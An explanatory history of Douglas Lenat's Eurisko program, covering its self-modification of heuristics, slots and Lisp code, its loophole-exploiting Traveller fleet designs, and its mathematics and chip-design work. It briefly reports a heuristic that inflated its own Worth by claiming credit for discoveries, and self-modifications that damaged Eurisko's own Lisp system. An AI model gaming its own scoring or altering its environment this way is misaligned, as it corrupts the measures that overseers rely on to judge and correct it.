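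Lenat had reason to expect a low yield, because most of AM's intermediate heuristics were no more powerful than the general ones above them. A program that specializes a heuristic by one step will therefore usually get something no better than it started with. He called this the "shallow-tree problem." His experiments led him to favor analogy, which takes a heuristic from one field and builds a counterpart in another. But most of the new heuristics whose origins he described in detail came from generalization or specialization.

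Lenat reported that a surprising fraction of the generalized heuristics were not perceptibly different from the originals. To catch this, Eurisko had a rule that checked whether a supposedly broader concept had any examples that the old one lacked. The rule was even more useful for heuristics than for mathematics.

Some changes did improve a heuristic. Lenat's clearest example is R26, which compares two slots that hold the same type of value. If the slot that is usually less interesting is the more interesting one in a particular unit, R26 creates a similar unit with that slot's contents in the other slot. In mathematics, the two slots could be NonExamples and Examples. When a concept's non-examples are more interesting than its examples, R26 defines a new concept that has those non-examples as its examples. This is one way to get from composite numbers to primes.

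Eurisko also applied R26 to R26 itself, using the slots IfEnoughTime and IfPotentiallyRelevant. Having enough time is usually a minor concern, but R26 was slow and tended to produce an explosion of new concepts. The new version, R26′, did the same thing as R26 but at better times, because its quick check also required that plenty of processor time be available. The Worth of R26′ rose while that of R26 fell, and Eurisko eventually archived R26.

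Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons (1982), in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, gave another example of a heuristic making a modest improvement to itself. It recommended looking for specializations of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time. This description fit the heuristic too, so it could be applied to itself. One of the useful results was a version that recommended extreme specializations of things that usually take up a lot of time.

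Eurisko could produce more substantial heuristics from very general ones. R22 looks for two slots of a unit that can hold the same type of value, and creates a heuristic for studying cases where the two values are equal. Lenat showed what it did with the unit for functions:

- From the two arguments of a function, it produced the advice to define g(x) = f(x, x). This turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling.
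- From an argument and the result, it produced the advice to look for values that a function leaves unchanged.
- From the domain and the range, it produced a rule that a function is interesting if the two coincide.

These are good heuristics, but the advice to define f(x, x) wasn't new. Lenat and colleagues used it to illustrate the heuristics that Lenat had written by hand for AM. R22 shows that Eurisko could derive a rule of this quality from a more general one, but it is weaker evidence that Eurisko could find good rules Lenat didn't already know.

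By April 1981, according to Lenat, Eurisko had created over 300 heuristics about heuristics, compared with 25 that people had written since the project began. The total is little evidence of their quality, since a single task could produce 298 of them.

### Adding new types of slot

Eurisko's slots were useful only while they stayed small. When the program moved into a new field, its units began to hold more information, and a slot that had worked well could grow too large.

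The Parts slot had held very few entries until Lenat's chip-design work with Bert Sutherland and James Gibbons, in which the new devices had dozens of parts and sometimes hundreds. According to Lenat, one heuristic looked for any type of slot that held, on average, at least three times as many entries as slots in general, and proposed splitting it. When Eurisko took up that task, another heuristic suggested grouping entries that had the same kind of definition, the same syntactic type, the same use, the same topic or a similar structure.

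Grouping by syntactic type worked because gates, doped regions, channel regions and wires each had a recognizable format. From then on, a device had slots such as Gates and DopedRegions instead of a Parts slot. Later the Terminals slot became overloaded too, and Eurisko suggested dividing it into InputTerminals and XorOutputTerminals, the latter for sets of terminals of which exactly one can be an output.

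A new slot took effect gradually. The slot's unit defined it and specified which other units could have it, so Eurisko could move existing entries into the new slot. Heuristics that dealt with the old slot also applied to the new one, and Eurisko could specialize them for it.

Lenat had tested an earlier version of the splitting rule in 1981 by merging the separate slots for extreme examples, typical examples and so on into one large Examples slot. The rule then made Eurisko look for ways to divide the slot again. This was a fair test of the mechanism, though Lenat had overloaded the slot himself. The Parts slot is better evidence because it filled up during real work.

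Eurisko could also define a slot by combining others. Take any two types of slot and a relation between them, such as "implies." One combination gives a slot called CanTrigger, which lists the heuristics that might become relevant after a given heuristic makes a conjecture. With n types of slot and m relations, there are mn² such combinations. Lenat's log of March 24, 1981 shows Eurisko starting up with 57 slots, which would allow 3,249 combinations for each relation. Most would be useless, so heuristics chose which to try and deleted any that didn't help in finding or stating a valuable concept. (His report of the following month puts the number of slot types at almost a thousand, most of them defined from others. It may have counted slots that Eurisko derived as it ran, or described a different version.)

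New slots could lead to new heuristics. Lenat's main example concerned AM, which he thought lacked the common sense to expect more from unique factorization than from Goldbach's conjecture. AM had defined primes using divisors, so the DefinedUsing slot of Primes contained Divisors-of. The GoodConjecUnits slot, which listed the concepts that figured in good conjectures about primes, also contained Divisors-of. Eurisko found the same overlap in several other units. The resulting heuristic, H99, was that anything in a unit's DefinedUsing slot also belonged in its GoodConjecUnits slot.

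This single entry had the effect of a new heuristic. Whenever Eurisko defined a concept X in terms of Y, it now looked for conjectures connecting X and Y.

A second heuristic, H100, created a slot for the relations among the entries in GoodConjecUnits. "Inverse" appeared in this slot for several concepts, so Eurisko began to predict it for new ones. If it defined a concept using divisors, it would now also look for conjectures about multiplication (the inverse of finding divisors) and rate them more highly. With these additions, Eurisko would have rated unique factorization above Goldbach's conjecture.

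Eurisko had in effect derived the rule that Lenat added to AM by hand in one of his reruns. He knew in advance which rule he wanted, so the example shows how such a discovery could happen more than how often it would. But he also tried the new slot on caricatured data about Americans' incomes and spending, and Eurisko conjectured that the middle class spends all its income. When he removed H100, Eurisko never created the slot or found the conjecture.

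According to Lenat, Eurisko defined an average of one new type of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The rate was higher in mathematics, where about 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot. Four of these slot types were for heuristics only. Eurisko added IfConstant, IfIdentity and IfUnchanged because so many new functions returned a constant, returned their input, or were the same as the function they came from. The fourth, ThenConjecture, held the part of a heuristic that makes conjectures.

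### Changing Lisp code

Lenat wanted Eurisko to have a unit for every function in its own code and every Lisp function that code used. By 1983 he had entered 200 of the most common functions in Interlisp, his version of Lisp, and about half of Eurisko's own functions had units. Eurisko could collect data about these functions and modify them, just as it did with mathematical operations.

Eurisko's best-known discovery in this area concerned EQ and EQUAL, two functions that test whether things are the same. EQ tests whether its arguments are the same object in the computer's memory, while EQUAL tests whether they have the same structure. Two separately built copies of the list (A B) are therefore EQUAL but not EQ. EQ is faster because it doesn't have to compare the lists' contents.

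Eurisko started with a unit for each of the Lisp equality tests EQ and EQUAL, and no recorded connection between them. Lenat reported that it collected examples and non-examples of both and correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL, so that the program would run the slower test only if the faster one failed. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster. A bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Interlisp for Xerox's Lisp machines, had made EQUAL much slower than EQ when its two arguments were the same object. The bug was fixed immediately.

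A heuristic about extreme cases led to a related result by directing Eurisko to cases where EQUAL ran unusually fast. Eurisko produced a function that timed EQUAL to test whether two equal lists were the same object. Lenat called this result strange. The function works only if EQUAL finishes early when its arguments are the same object, so Eurisko presumably produced it after the fix.

Eurisko went on to use its discovery on its own code, with much worse results. One of its general heuristics was to replace a function with a faster one that could often do the same job. Eurisko specialized this into a Lisp rule to use EQ instead of EQUAL when possible. Lenat considered this valid advice, but it is difficult to know when the replacement is safe. EQ gives the wrong answer for two separate copies of a list, and Lenat had usually written EQUAL for a reason, so most of the replacements were bugs.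 Eurisko also tried replacing EQ with EQUAL, which was mostly useless, with occasional improvements.

Eurisko then studied the difference between EQ and EQUAL. It defined the set of structures that can be EQUAL without being EQ, and then the set of everything else. The second set consists of atoms, the indivisible symbols from which Lisp lists are built. This was a real concept that Lenat had not pointed out to the program. Lisp's CDR operation returns everything in a list after the first element. Atoms have no such remainder, but Eurisko began overwriting their CDRs anyway, which damaged the Lisp system it was running in. Lenat joked that, like humankind, Eurisko had discovered atoms and could now destroy its environment. He found the damage hard to prevent.

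Eurisko similarly replaced APPEND with NCONC. Both functions join two lists, but APPEND copies the first list, while NCONC saves time by altering it. If another part of the program is still using that list, it gets the altered version. After the EQ and NCONC substitutions, Eurisko defined a class of Lisp functions that are fast but dangerous. Lenat thought this concept was useful for any Interlisp programmer.

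Eurisko also tried to generalize some functions by removing one of the conditions joined by AND, but this often caused errors. In Lisp, AND evaluates its conditions in order and stops at the first one that fails, so programmers often use an early condition to make a later one safe. For example, a function might check that something is a list before looking at its first element, which can otherwise cause a crash. Eurisko derived a heuristic that recognized this use of AND and recommended removing conditions only when their order doesn't matter.

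One such error proved useful. In the chip-design work, a function checked that a position was inside a rectangular grid before looking at the neighboring cells. Eurisko removed the check, and the grid wrapped around, so a cell on the right edge had a neighbor on the left edge. With this layout, Eurisko found a very small design for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. When people examined the design, they found the bug. But Lenat pointed out that the design would work in three dimensions, on a strip given a half-twist and joined at the ends.

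Lenat concluded that a large program is carefully engineered, with thousands of interdependent parts, and that most small changes to it either do nothing or cause a disaster. Eurisko succeeded in changing Lisp functions only when they were written as units, with the code divided among small slots. The same condition had made it possible to change heuristics.

### Changing the control loop

According to Lenat, Eurisko split and merged agendas, varied how it ran heuristics, and occasionally put together a new procedure for running them. But it never managed to improve the code of the loop itself. He wrote that the attempts had "always resulted in bugs" because the program had not mastered programming or models of learning. He didn't describe any particular attempt.

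Part of the difficulty was probably that the loop ran everything else. If Eurisko produced a bad heuristic, the loop kept running and other heuristics could find and delete it, but a fault in the loop could stop the heuristics that might have repaired it. Ordinary heuristics could also cause this kind of trouble. Lenat found that in very long runs Eurisko invented new ways of getting into infinite loops, such as a heuristic that changed the situation so that it would soon fire again. Much of his work in 1981 went into helping the program detect and break out of these loops. Later, after one heuristic raised its own Worth by claiming credit for discoveries, he also put a small part of the code beyond the reach of Eurisko's rules.

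| What Eurisko changed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Replaced AND with OR in H12 | Mostly useless variants, some lasting rules about what to avoid, and a few improvements such as R26′ |
| Types of slot | Split Parts into Gates, DopedRegions and others | Rare but useful, at about one new type for every seven new heuristics |
| Lisp code | Replaced EQUAL with EQ | One bug found in Interlisp-D, occasional improvements, and many new bugs |
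| Control loop | No published example | Always bugs |

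## Designing fleets for the Traveller tournaments of 1981 and 1982

Random changes to Eurisko's own code usually broke it. Designs for imaginary warships were safer to experiment with, because the program could check a changed design against the Traveller rules and then test in a simulated battle whether the change had helped. Lenat used Eurisko this way to prepare for the two tournaments.

### Trillion Credit Squadron

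Traveller is a science-fiction role-playing game published by Game Designers' Workshop (GDW) of Normal, Illinois. The tournaments used one of its supplements, Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS). According to Wikipedia's *Traveller Adventure 5*, players design squadrons of starships on a budget of one trillion credits and use them to battle each other.

A player starts by designing individual ships. Armor protects a ship but makes it heavier and less agile, and therefore easier to hit. A more powerful engine needs more fuel. A ship can carry many small weapons, grouped into batteries, and one huge "spinal" weapon that can destroy another ship with a single shot.

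The player then combines the ships into a fleet, which has to meet further conditions. A forum thread by the Traveller player collins355, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, includes the conditions for that year. No ship could use technology above level 12 on the game's scale. The fleet had to be able to "jump" a set distance faster than light. Ships with at least 10% of the fleet's total fuel capacity also had to be able to scoop fuel from a gas giant.

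In battle, each side divides its ships between a battle line and a reserve behind it, and the two sides exchange fire in rounds. Players choose targets and move ships between the line and the reserve, but they decide little else. Lenat considered most battles "tactically trivial" and thought the designs decided the outcome. This suited Eurisko, as did the length of the rules, which filled well over a hundred pages.

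Lenat concluded that neither a systematic search of the possible fleets nor random sampling was likely to succeed. He estimated that a ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 values each, and that a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. That makes 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship and about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a fleet of 100, before subtracting illegal designs and fleets that differ only in the order of their ships. A computer that takes two minutes to simulate a battle can simulate about 260,000 a year.

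GDW's designers had analyzed the game with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best way to spend a limited budget, and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 giant ships. Most players in the tournament had a similar view.

There are too many possible fleets to try them all, but a search can still start with a reasonable fleet and keep any small change that wins battles. The online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* is about whether ordinary methods could have designed a winning fleet.

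### What Lenat entered by hand

The 146 units that Lenat added for the game covered weapons, such as missiles and meson guns, and defenses, such as screens and armor. They also covered the kinds of damage a ship could suffer, such as the loss of fuel, crew or computing power, and how to work out the effects of each. Together, the units specified the rules of the game and the constraints on design. Eurisko added over a hundred more, but these were trivial. Each was a task to study one of Lenat's concepts and a record of what happened when Eurisko worked on it.

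Two of Lenat's units represented new activities, playing a game and running a simulation. To manage the simulations, he wrote three heuristics, H61 to H63, which checked whether a battle was over, projected its outcome and looked for infinite loops. They tracked the relative strength of the two sides. If one side was always ahead and its lead kept growing, Eurisko could declare it the winner without finishing the battle. If the strengths hardly changed for several rounds, Eurisko could declare a draw. Lenat later added tic-tac-toe and Go to make sure that the concepts about games were general.

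He also supplied a starting fleet, which looked good to him and was close to what most players eventually brought. It had 20 large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armored, with some small weapons and one huge spinal weapon.

### The design loop

From this starting fleet, Eurisko went through a cycle of changing designs and fighting battles:

1. Change the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discard any fleet that breaks the rules.
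2. Simulate a battle between two fleets.
3. Isolate the differences between the winner and the loser. The fleets were often similar, and differed mainly in the design of particular ships.
4. Frame many general rules, any one of which would have been enough to favor the winning design.
5. Check these candidates against any relevant battles on record.
6. If more than one candidate is left, design new fleets that each follow one rule and violate the others, and simulate battles between them.
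7. Use the rules that survive to restrict later changes.

Suppose the winning fleet had more ships and thicker armor. Either difference could explain the win. If the recorded battles didn't show which one did, Eurisko could pit a fleet with more ships and thin armor against one with fewer ships and thick armor. A program that only kept the winning fleet would keep both features without testing which one mattered.

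Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth somewhat. It treated such a circle like a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve, and tried a very different fleet next.

The changes were random at first, but patterns soon appeared: fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships, and more armor. Over many battles, the designs traded agility for heavier and heavier armor, and large numbers of small missiles gradually replaced huge spinal weapons. The rules that Eurisko drew from these battles applied to ship design under the TCS rules of 1981 and to little else.

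Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He deleted heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%.

### Machine time and number of battles

Lenat reported that Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of processor time on fleet design. According to Johnson, it fought about 10,000 battles, each lasting 2 to 30 minutes, before it arrived at the winning fleet. The two figures are compatible, since the battles would have averaged 7.8 minutes if they took up all the time.

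But the 1,300 hours probably include the work for the second tournament, since the journal received Lenat's paper in August 1982. In the 1982 version of *The Nature of Heuristics*, he had put the total at roughly 500 hours. If all 10,000 battles took place in that time, they would have averaged three minutes each, which is possible but close to the minimum. That would also have left almost no time for designing fleets or analyzing results, so the number of battles before the first tournament may have been lower.

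The schedule was also tight, since Lenat was still entering units a month before the tournament. Thirty 12-hour nights come to 360 hours, so he would have needed more than one machine on at least some nights. This agrees with his statement that he left Eurisko running overnight on one or more Xerox machines.

### The 1981 fleet

GDW printed Lenat's fleet in the tenth issue of its magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*. The magazine called it the "most unique" fleet and didn't mention a computer, according to a 1995 mailing-list exchange by Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*. The list, as collins355 reproduced it, contains 96 ships in six classes:

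| Class | Number | Tons | Crew | List price (billions of credits) | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 131 | 13.0 | Heavy armor and many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 170 | 17.6 | A fast, well-armed tanker |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Not given | 22.3 | A large meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 263 | 27.8 | A very large particle accelerator |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 19 | 0.9 | Very agile and hard to hit |
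| Bee | 3 | 99 | 2 | 0.1 | A fighter with no agility |

The Wasps and Bees traveled inside larger ships, so only 86 ships were on the table at the start.

The Eurisko class, the main fighting ships, were hollowed-out asteroids, which the game calls buffered planetoids. Players in the online discussion *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* reconstructed the class from the game's design rules and calculated that the hull cost only 8 million of the ship's roughly 13 billion credits. Armor, engines and the power plant accounted for most of the rest.

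Other players apparently found similar designs. Housman (1982), who ran some of the tournaments, reported in a draft of new rules, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, that "Rocks" had won in 1981 instead of the wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers" many people expected. He thought the best weapon was the nuclear missile. Missiles weighed nothing under the rules, and launchers never ran out of them. Spinal weapons lost power too quickly when damaged to be worth their high price.

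At list prices, the 96 ships cost 1.227 trillion credits, well over the budget. According to the players' reconstruction, the fleet was legal because each ship cost 80% of its list price, plus a one-time charge of 21% of the list price for each class. The total for all six classes was then 998.6 billion credits, just inside the budget. The 75 ships of the main class took up about 78% of the budget at the discounted price. One participant in the same discussion put their share at over 97%, but that figure uses the full list price.

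**The fuel ships.** The list also helps to explain the Garters, which puzzled some players because tankers seem pointless in a tournament and these had so many weapons. Asteroids can't scoop fuel from a gas giant, so the fleet needed other ships that could. The Garters held only about 6% of the fleet's internal fuel capacity. Together with the Quellers, the lifeboat killers described below, they held 13%, or 10.7% counting the external tanks, so the fleet met the 10% requirement only if the Quellers also served as fuel ships.

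Lenat wrote in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that the heuristic that turns multiplication into squaring, by giving a function the same input twice, led in fleet design to the idea of using warships as tankers. When ships in the battle line were moderately damaged, they could trade places with the tankers in the rear, and the fleet would lose little firepower. Lenat added that the organizers slowed such exchanges in the 1982 rules.

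### Nearly extreme designs

Eurisko derived from its battles the fairly general heuristic that the best choice in almost all TCS design decisions was close to an extreme but not at it. For example, the main ships had an Agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and one of each type of small weapon, instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships, just under the legal maximum, which Lenat gave as 100.

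The published list matches Lenat's account on the Agility of 2 and the 96 ships. The limit of 100 is less certain, because the conditions in collins355's thread allow the fleet 200 pilots, while a wargamer's blog post, *Note to Self* (2025), gives the limit as 100.

The ships' sizes follow the same pattern. The Cisor class weighed 19,980 tons, and according to a reply in the same thread, ships of 20,000 tons or more are easier to hit. When a game has many thresholds like this one, designs that stop just short of them do well, which may be why "nearly extreme" worked so well in TCS. "Nearly extreme" would be poor advice for a game whose trade-offs changed smoothly.

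The single weapons were there to absorb damage. Lenat wrote that most of the ships had one laser among their 50 or so batteries for this purpose. Housman explained that a hit destroyed one battery if the ship had several of that kind, but only reduced the battery's strength by one step if the ship had just one. Hans Rancke-Madsen, in the exchange by Munn and colleagues, added that the defending player chose which weapon took the hit. Each main ship had one laser of strength 3 and one energy weapon of strength 4, which together could absorb seven hits before the ship lost any of its missiles.

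Armor stopped the energy gun's fire, but one on each ship was still useful as padding, despite the weapon's low Worth in Eurisko.

In standard notation, the published list gives each main ship 29 missile batteries, but some players suspected that Lenat had redefined one of the symbols and that the real number was 54. They calculated that a ship with 29 batteries would need a crew of 108 and one with 54 would need 133. The published crew of 131 favors the larger number, as does Lenat's own figure of about 50 batteries.

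### The crew-size loophole

As an example of a loophole, Lenat cited the rule for crew losses. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. According to Lenat, Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

No class in the published list has a crew of 101. The trick doesn't seem to have worked for the ships that made up most of the fleet, because a hit would reduce the crew of one from 131 to 100, and the players calculated that it needed at least 108. Lenat didn't say which fleet the trick came from. It could have been used on the Cisor class, whose crew is missing from the list, on ships in the 1982 fleet, or only on designs that Eurisko tried along the way.

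### The unhittable ship and the ship built to kill it

Some of the strangest ships in the fleet came from lucky accidents rather than gradual improvement. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side. It was tiny, unarmored and extremely agile, and the large enemy ships could not hit it, round after round. Eurisko then made it a design rule to include one such ship in the fleet.

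A very general heuristic then searched for a ship that could destroy the lifeboat. It eventually found one with a large guidance computer, the slowest engines possible for its size, and a single enormous accelerator. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam glanced off heavy armor, but it was very easy to aim. An ordinary warship would quickly have destroyed the new ship. Lenat included it in his fleet only in case an opponent had also thought of the lifeboat, and was a little disappointed that nobody had.

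The 1981 repair rules made the small ship valuable. A player who was losing could leave only the unhittable ship in the battle line, withdraw and repair the others, and in effect restart the battle. The player could repeat this until the battle was going well, so the fleet could avoid losing as long as the small ship survived.

The Wasps and Quellers in the published list clearly correspond to these two designs, but several details differ from Lenat's description. He wrote of one small ship and "a couple" of killers, while the list has seven Wasps and three Quellers. He called the small ship purely defensive, but each Wasp had a missile battery. It also had as much armor as the main ships, although the lifeboat that inspired it had none. The killer he described had no armor and one weapon, while a Queller had dozens of small batteries and some armor, though less than the main ships. Lenat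 may have simplified his account, or described the designs as Eurisko first found them.

### A typical battle

Almost all the other fleets in the 1981 tournament consisted of about 20 ships with light armor, fairly high agility, a huge spinal weapon and many beam weapons. Lenat gave these figures for a typical battle against one of them:

| Exchanges of fire | Enemy ships left | Lenat's ships left |
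|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | Not given |

In the first four exchanges, Lenat lost 50 ships and the enemy lost 19, but Lenat's ships were much cheaper. An enemy ship cost about 50 billion credits, a twentieth of the budget, and a ship of Lenat's main class cost about 10.4 billion after the discount. The enemy had therefore lost about 950 billion credits' worth of ships, and Lenat about 520 billion.

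The enemy also lost a larger share of its firepower each time. After the first exchange, it had lost a quarter of its ships and Lenat less than a sixth of his.

Lenat's totals include the 21 specialty ships, which he said never had to enter the battle line. All 50 losses must then have come from the 75 main ships, so two-thirds of those were lost. In the 1982 version of *The Nature of Heuristics*, he had put the usual loss at about a third. The fleet wins in both accounts, but by a smaller margin if the later totals are right.

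### The first tournament, July 1981

The tournament took place at Origins, a national games convention, in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend. It had six rounds, and players were out after one loss. The organizers restored the winner's fleet after each battle, so heavy losses in one battle had no effect on the next. Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it, and he had no practice rounds.

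Lenat's first opponent fought, and the battle ended much as in the table. The second did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The next opponents resigned in their first or second round of combat. Most battles in the tournament took two to four hours, but most of his took a few minutes.

Lenat called the battle in the table the most common course of his tournament games. By his own account, however, only the first opponent can have fought to the end. The fleet's other victories came largely from players deciding that they couldn't win. Their judgment is some evidence of the fleet's strength, since they knew the game better than Lenat did, but the fleet was tested less in play than six victories suggest.

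The opponent in the final also had a fleet with heavy armor, low agility and few large weapons. He had no fast ships and nothing that could destroy one. Lenat explained that if he were losing, he would leave his fast ship in the line, withdraw and repair the others, and repeat this until he was winning. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered, so the specialty ships did not have to fire. This was the only time they mattered in the tournament.

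The runner-up's fleet is important evidence about what Eurisko contributed. Lenat described it as similar to his own but less extreme, and nothing in his account suggests that a computer designed it. A person could therefore work out from the rulebook that armor and small weapons were better than huge guns. Eurisko's fleet also had the unhittable ship and the repair trick, which decided the final.

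By winning, Lenat became an honorary admiral in the Traveller navy and, he wrote, the top-ranked player in the United States. But *Note to Self* lists three national TCS tournaments in 1981, with no playoff among the winners. Martin Misciagna won at Gen Con East in New Jersey, and Mike Moline won at Gen Con in Wisconsin. The blog's author thinks Lenat would have won a playoff, because the other two had conventional fleets.

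Some players later argued that the organizers should have disqualified Lenat because his ships carried their jump fuel in drop tanks, which are external tanks that a ship can jettison. A ship that lost its tanks in battle could be stranded, which would be a serious weakness in a war but didn't matter in a tournament. A participant in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* replied that drop tanks were legal in 1981 and 1982 and banned from 1983. Lenat also listed the ban among the changes for 1983, so the objection seems to be mistaken.

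### New rules and a second win, 1982

Lenat wrote that the result chagrined the tournament directors, who changed the rules to eliminate the designs Eurisko had found. Housman's draft supports this in part. He proposed abolishing repairs, which would make the unhittable ship nearly useless, and giving every attack on a fighter some chance of success. He also wanted a hit to destroy a small battery outright, even if it was the only one of its kind, which would end the use of single lasers as padding.

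But Housman had other reasons for wanting changes. Some games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result, while others had got through only three rounds in five hours. He also wanted to limit the supply of missiles. One of the most important changes, the higher technology level, was not a reaction to Lenat. As players pointed out in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, the TCS booklet had already set the level at 12 for 1981, 13 for 1982 and 14 for 1983. Power, agility and large weapons were all much cheaper at level 13.

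The new fleet was almost the opposite of the old one. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armor. It still had no large weapons, even though they were now much cheaper. Lenat reported that experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had at the previous year's.

Many of the specific designs and design rules from 1981 were now illegal or useless, but Lenat wrote that most of the general heuristics about the game were still valid. With the "nearly extreme" rule, Eurisko quickly designed a ship with practically no defense. That ship had a key role in the final at the University of Maryland, where the opponent once again resigned without firing a shot.

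This is the best evidence that Eurisko had learned something useful beyond a single winning fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, and that in the first year a week would not have been enough time to find a good design. But he may have had some warning. A copy of Housman's draft dated February 4, 1982 is among Lenat's files at Stanford, and the rise to technology level 13 was no secret. Lenat also didn't report how many hours the second design took, or compare it with a run that started without the old heuristics.

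The 1982 fleet is harder to check than the first. *Note to Self* reports an unsuccessful search for a list of its ships. The fleet may also have used another trick. Lenat wrote that the new rules made it advantageous for a damaged ship to fire on itself and sink, so that it would not reduce the agility of the whole fleet. In a forum thread, *Software to run TCS battles for HG*, a player likewise recalled Lenat's idea of shooting his own slowest ship. Neither account makes clear whether Lenat ever did this in a tournament.

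### Why Lenat did not enter in 1983

In the paper he revised in October 1982, Lenat expected to compete again. He wrote that changes including the ban on drop tanks would require a completely new design, and that "we look forward to the new challenge."

By 1984 Lenat was telling a different story. He told Johnson that the organizers had been very unhappy about the second win and had "basically asked us not to compete again." He said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he did not want that, so he stayed out. K. Eric Drexler gave much the same account in *Engines of Creation*, which Munn and colleagues quoted, and later retellings repeated it.

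The two accounts don't contradict each other, since the organizers could have spoken to Lenat after October 1982. But the story of the threat appears to come from Lenat alone. None of these accounts quotes anyone at GDW, so it is hard to know whether the organizers made a serious threat or a half-joking request.

### Loopholes and real navies

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen. He did not claim that it had discovered anything important about naval warfare. Most of its findings depended on the fine details of the TCS rules, and he thought that few of them might apply to real ships. Under those rules, for example, one hit could cut a crew from 370 to 100, and a fleet could stop a battle to make repairs behind a single lifeboat, neither of which happens in real naval warfare.

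Lenat did not consider this a failure, because his aim was to win the tournament. He also thought that the game's lack of realism had helped. Any hundred-page model of the world must be incomplete. Human players designed fleets by analogy with real ones, so they produced the reasonable designs that GDW expected. Eurisko had no common sense about ships, so it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. Lenat joked that perhaps people would know the program had "arrived" when it first failed to win.

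Lenat concluded from Traveller that a program like Eurisko needed a large space of possibilities that people had not yet explored, preferably one where everyday intuition was a poor guide. It also needed a way to test ideas inside the computer. Of the other fields he tried, he thought the design of three-dimensional computer chips came closest to meeting these conditions.

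## Results in mathematics, chip design, simulated evolution and other games

Mathematics only partly met these conditions. A computer can test mathematical ideas internally, but people had been exploring the subject for thousands of years. Lenat still applied Eurisko to mathematics first, so the program can be compared with AM.

### Mathematics

Eurisko began with the same set theory concepts as AM and a condensed set of about 50 heuristics in place of AM's 243.

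Eurisko rediscovered much of what AM had found. In one example Lenat gave, a heuristic looks for inputs that make an operation return an extreme result. For the intersection of two sets, the empty set is an extreme result, so the heuristic led to the concept of disjoint sets, which have no members in common. Another heuristic, which gives an operation the same input twice, led to the conjecture that the union of a set with itself is the same set.

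Eurisko later discovered most of its number theory concepts itself, and Lenat then tidied them up by hand. For example, he replaced its factoring algorithm, which was correct but slow, with an efficient one.

By then Eurisko had about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours of running, it considered another thousand. According to Lenat, the program judged 200 of these interesting, and people later confirmed this by inspection. He didn't say who these people were, what standard they used, or whether they also looked at the 800 that Eurisko had rejected.

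Lenat thought that Eurisko's hit rate was slightly better than AM's, but the totals don't clearly support this. Eurisko's 200 out of 1,000 is 20%, while AM had 154 useful concepts in its first 500, or 31%, though Lenat did not judge the two programs by the same standard. Eurisko was also much slower. It considered about two concepts an hour, while AM had defined 200 in about an hour, though on a different machine. Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time trying to produce new heuristics and types of slot, which happened rarely but took a long time.

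The 200 interesting results included 11 heuristics and 7 types of slot. One of the heuristics was that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it's usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko derived this from a couple of cases in number theory. Multiplying numbers was quick, but the inverse, finding all the ways to factor a number, took longer than it would have taken to look for a better algorithm. Lenat thought Eurisko would have run better if it had started with this rule.

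This is sensible advice about computing, but it isn't specific to numbers. Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that so many great mathematicians had already explored these fields that there was little left to find by simple induction and analogy. He also thought his rigid, traditional representation of the mathematics might be to blame.

Lenat mentioned one new concept in an old field, the class of graphs in which any two connected points have only one shortest path between them. It came from an early trial in graph theory, but he didn't make clear whether AM or Eurisko had found it.

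### Three-dimensional chips

In July 1981, soon after the first Traveller tournament, Lenat began working on chip design with Gibbons, a Stanford professor, and Sutherland, who knew both AI and microelectronics. Gibbons had made the first "high-rise" chips, which have transistors in several layers. To add a layer, he deposited a thin film of silicon on the chip and melted it with a laser, so that it recrystallized into material good enough for transistors. Lenat and colleagues thought the main obstacle to taller chips was a lack of worthwhile designs. Nobody was yet an expert at designing high-rise chips, so there were no expert rules to enter into the program.

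Lenat reused some of his work on Traveller. On July 19, he made the unit for the set of all devices by copying and editing the unit for the set of all ships.

Eurisko put together a device, computed how its outputs depended on its inputs, checked whether this behavior matched a function it already had, and evaluated the result. These functions included logic operations, flip-flops and, from its earlier work, mathematical operations such as squaring. Eurisko rated a device highly if it did a known job with less space, time or power, or did two jobs in much less space than two separate devices would need.

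In the first experiment, Eurisko joined regions of silicon, applied electric fields and simulated the movement of charges. Some regions were doped, meaning they contained impurities that affect how silicon conducts. Electrons carry the current in n-doped silicon, and "holes" carry it in p-doped silicon. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it behaves like a positive charge.

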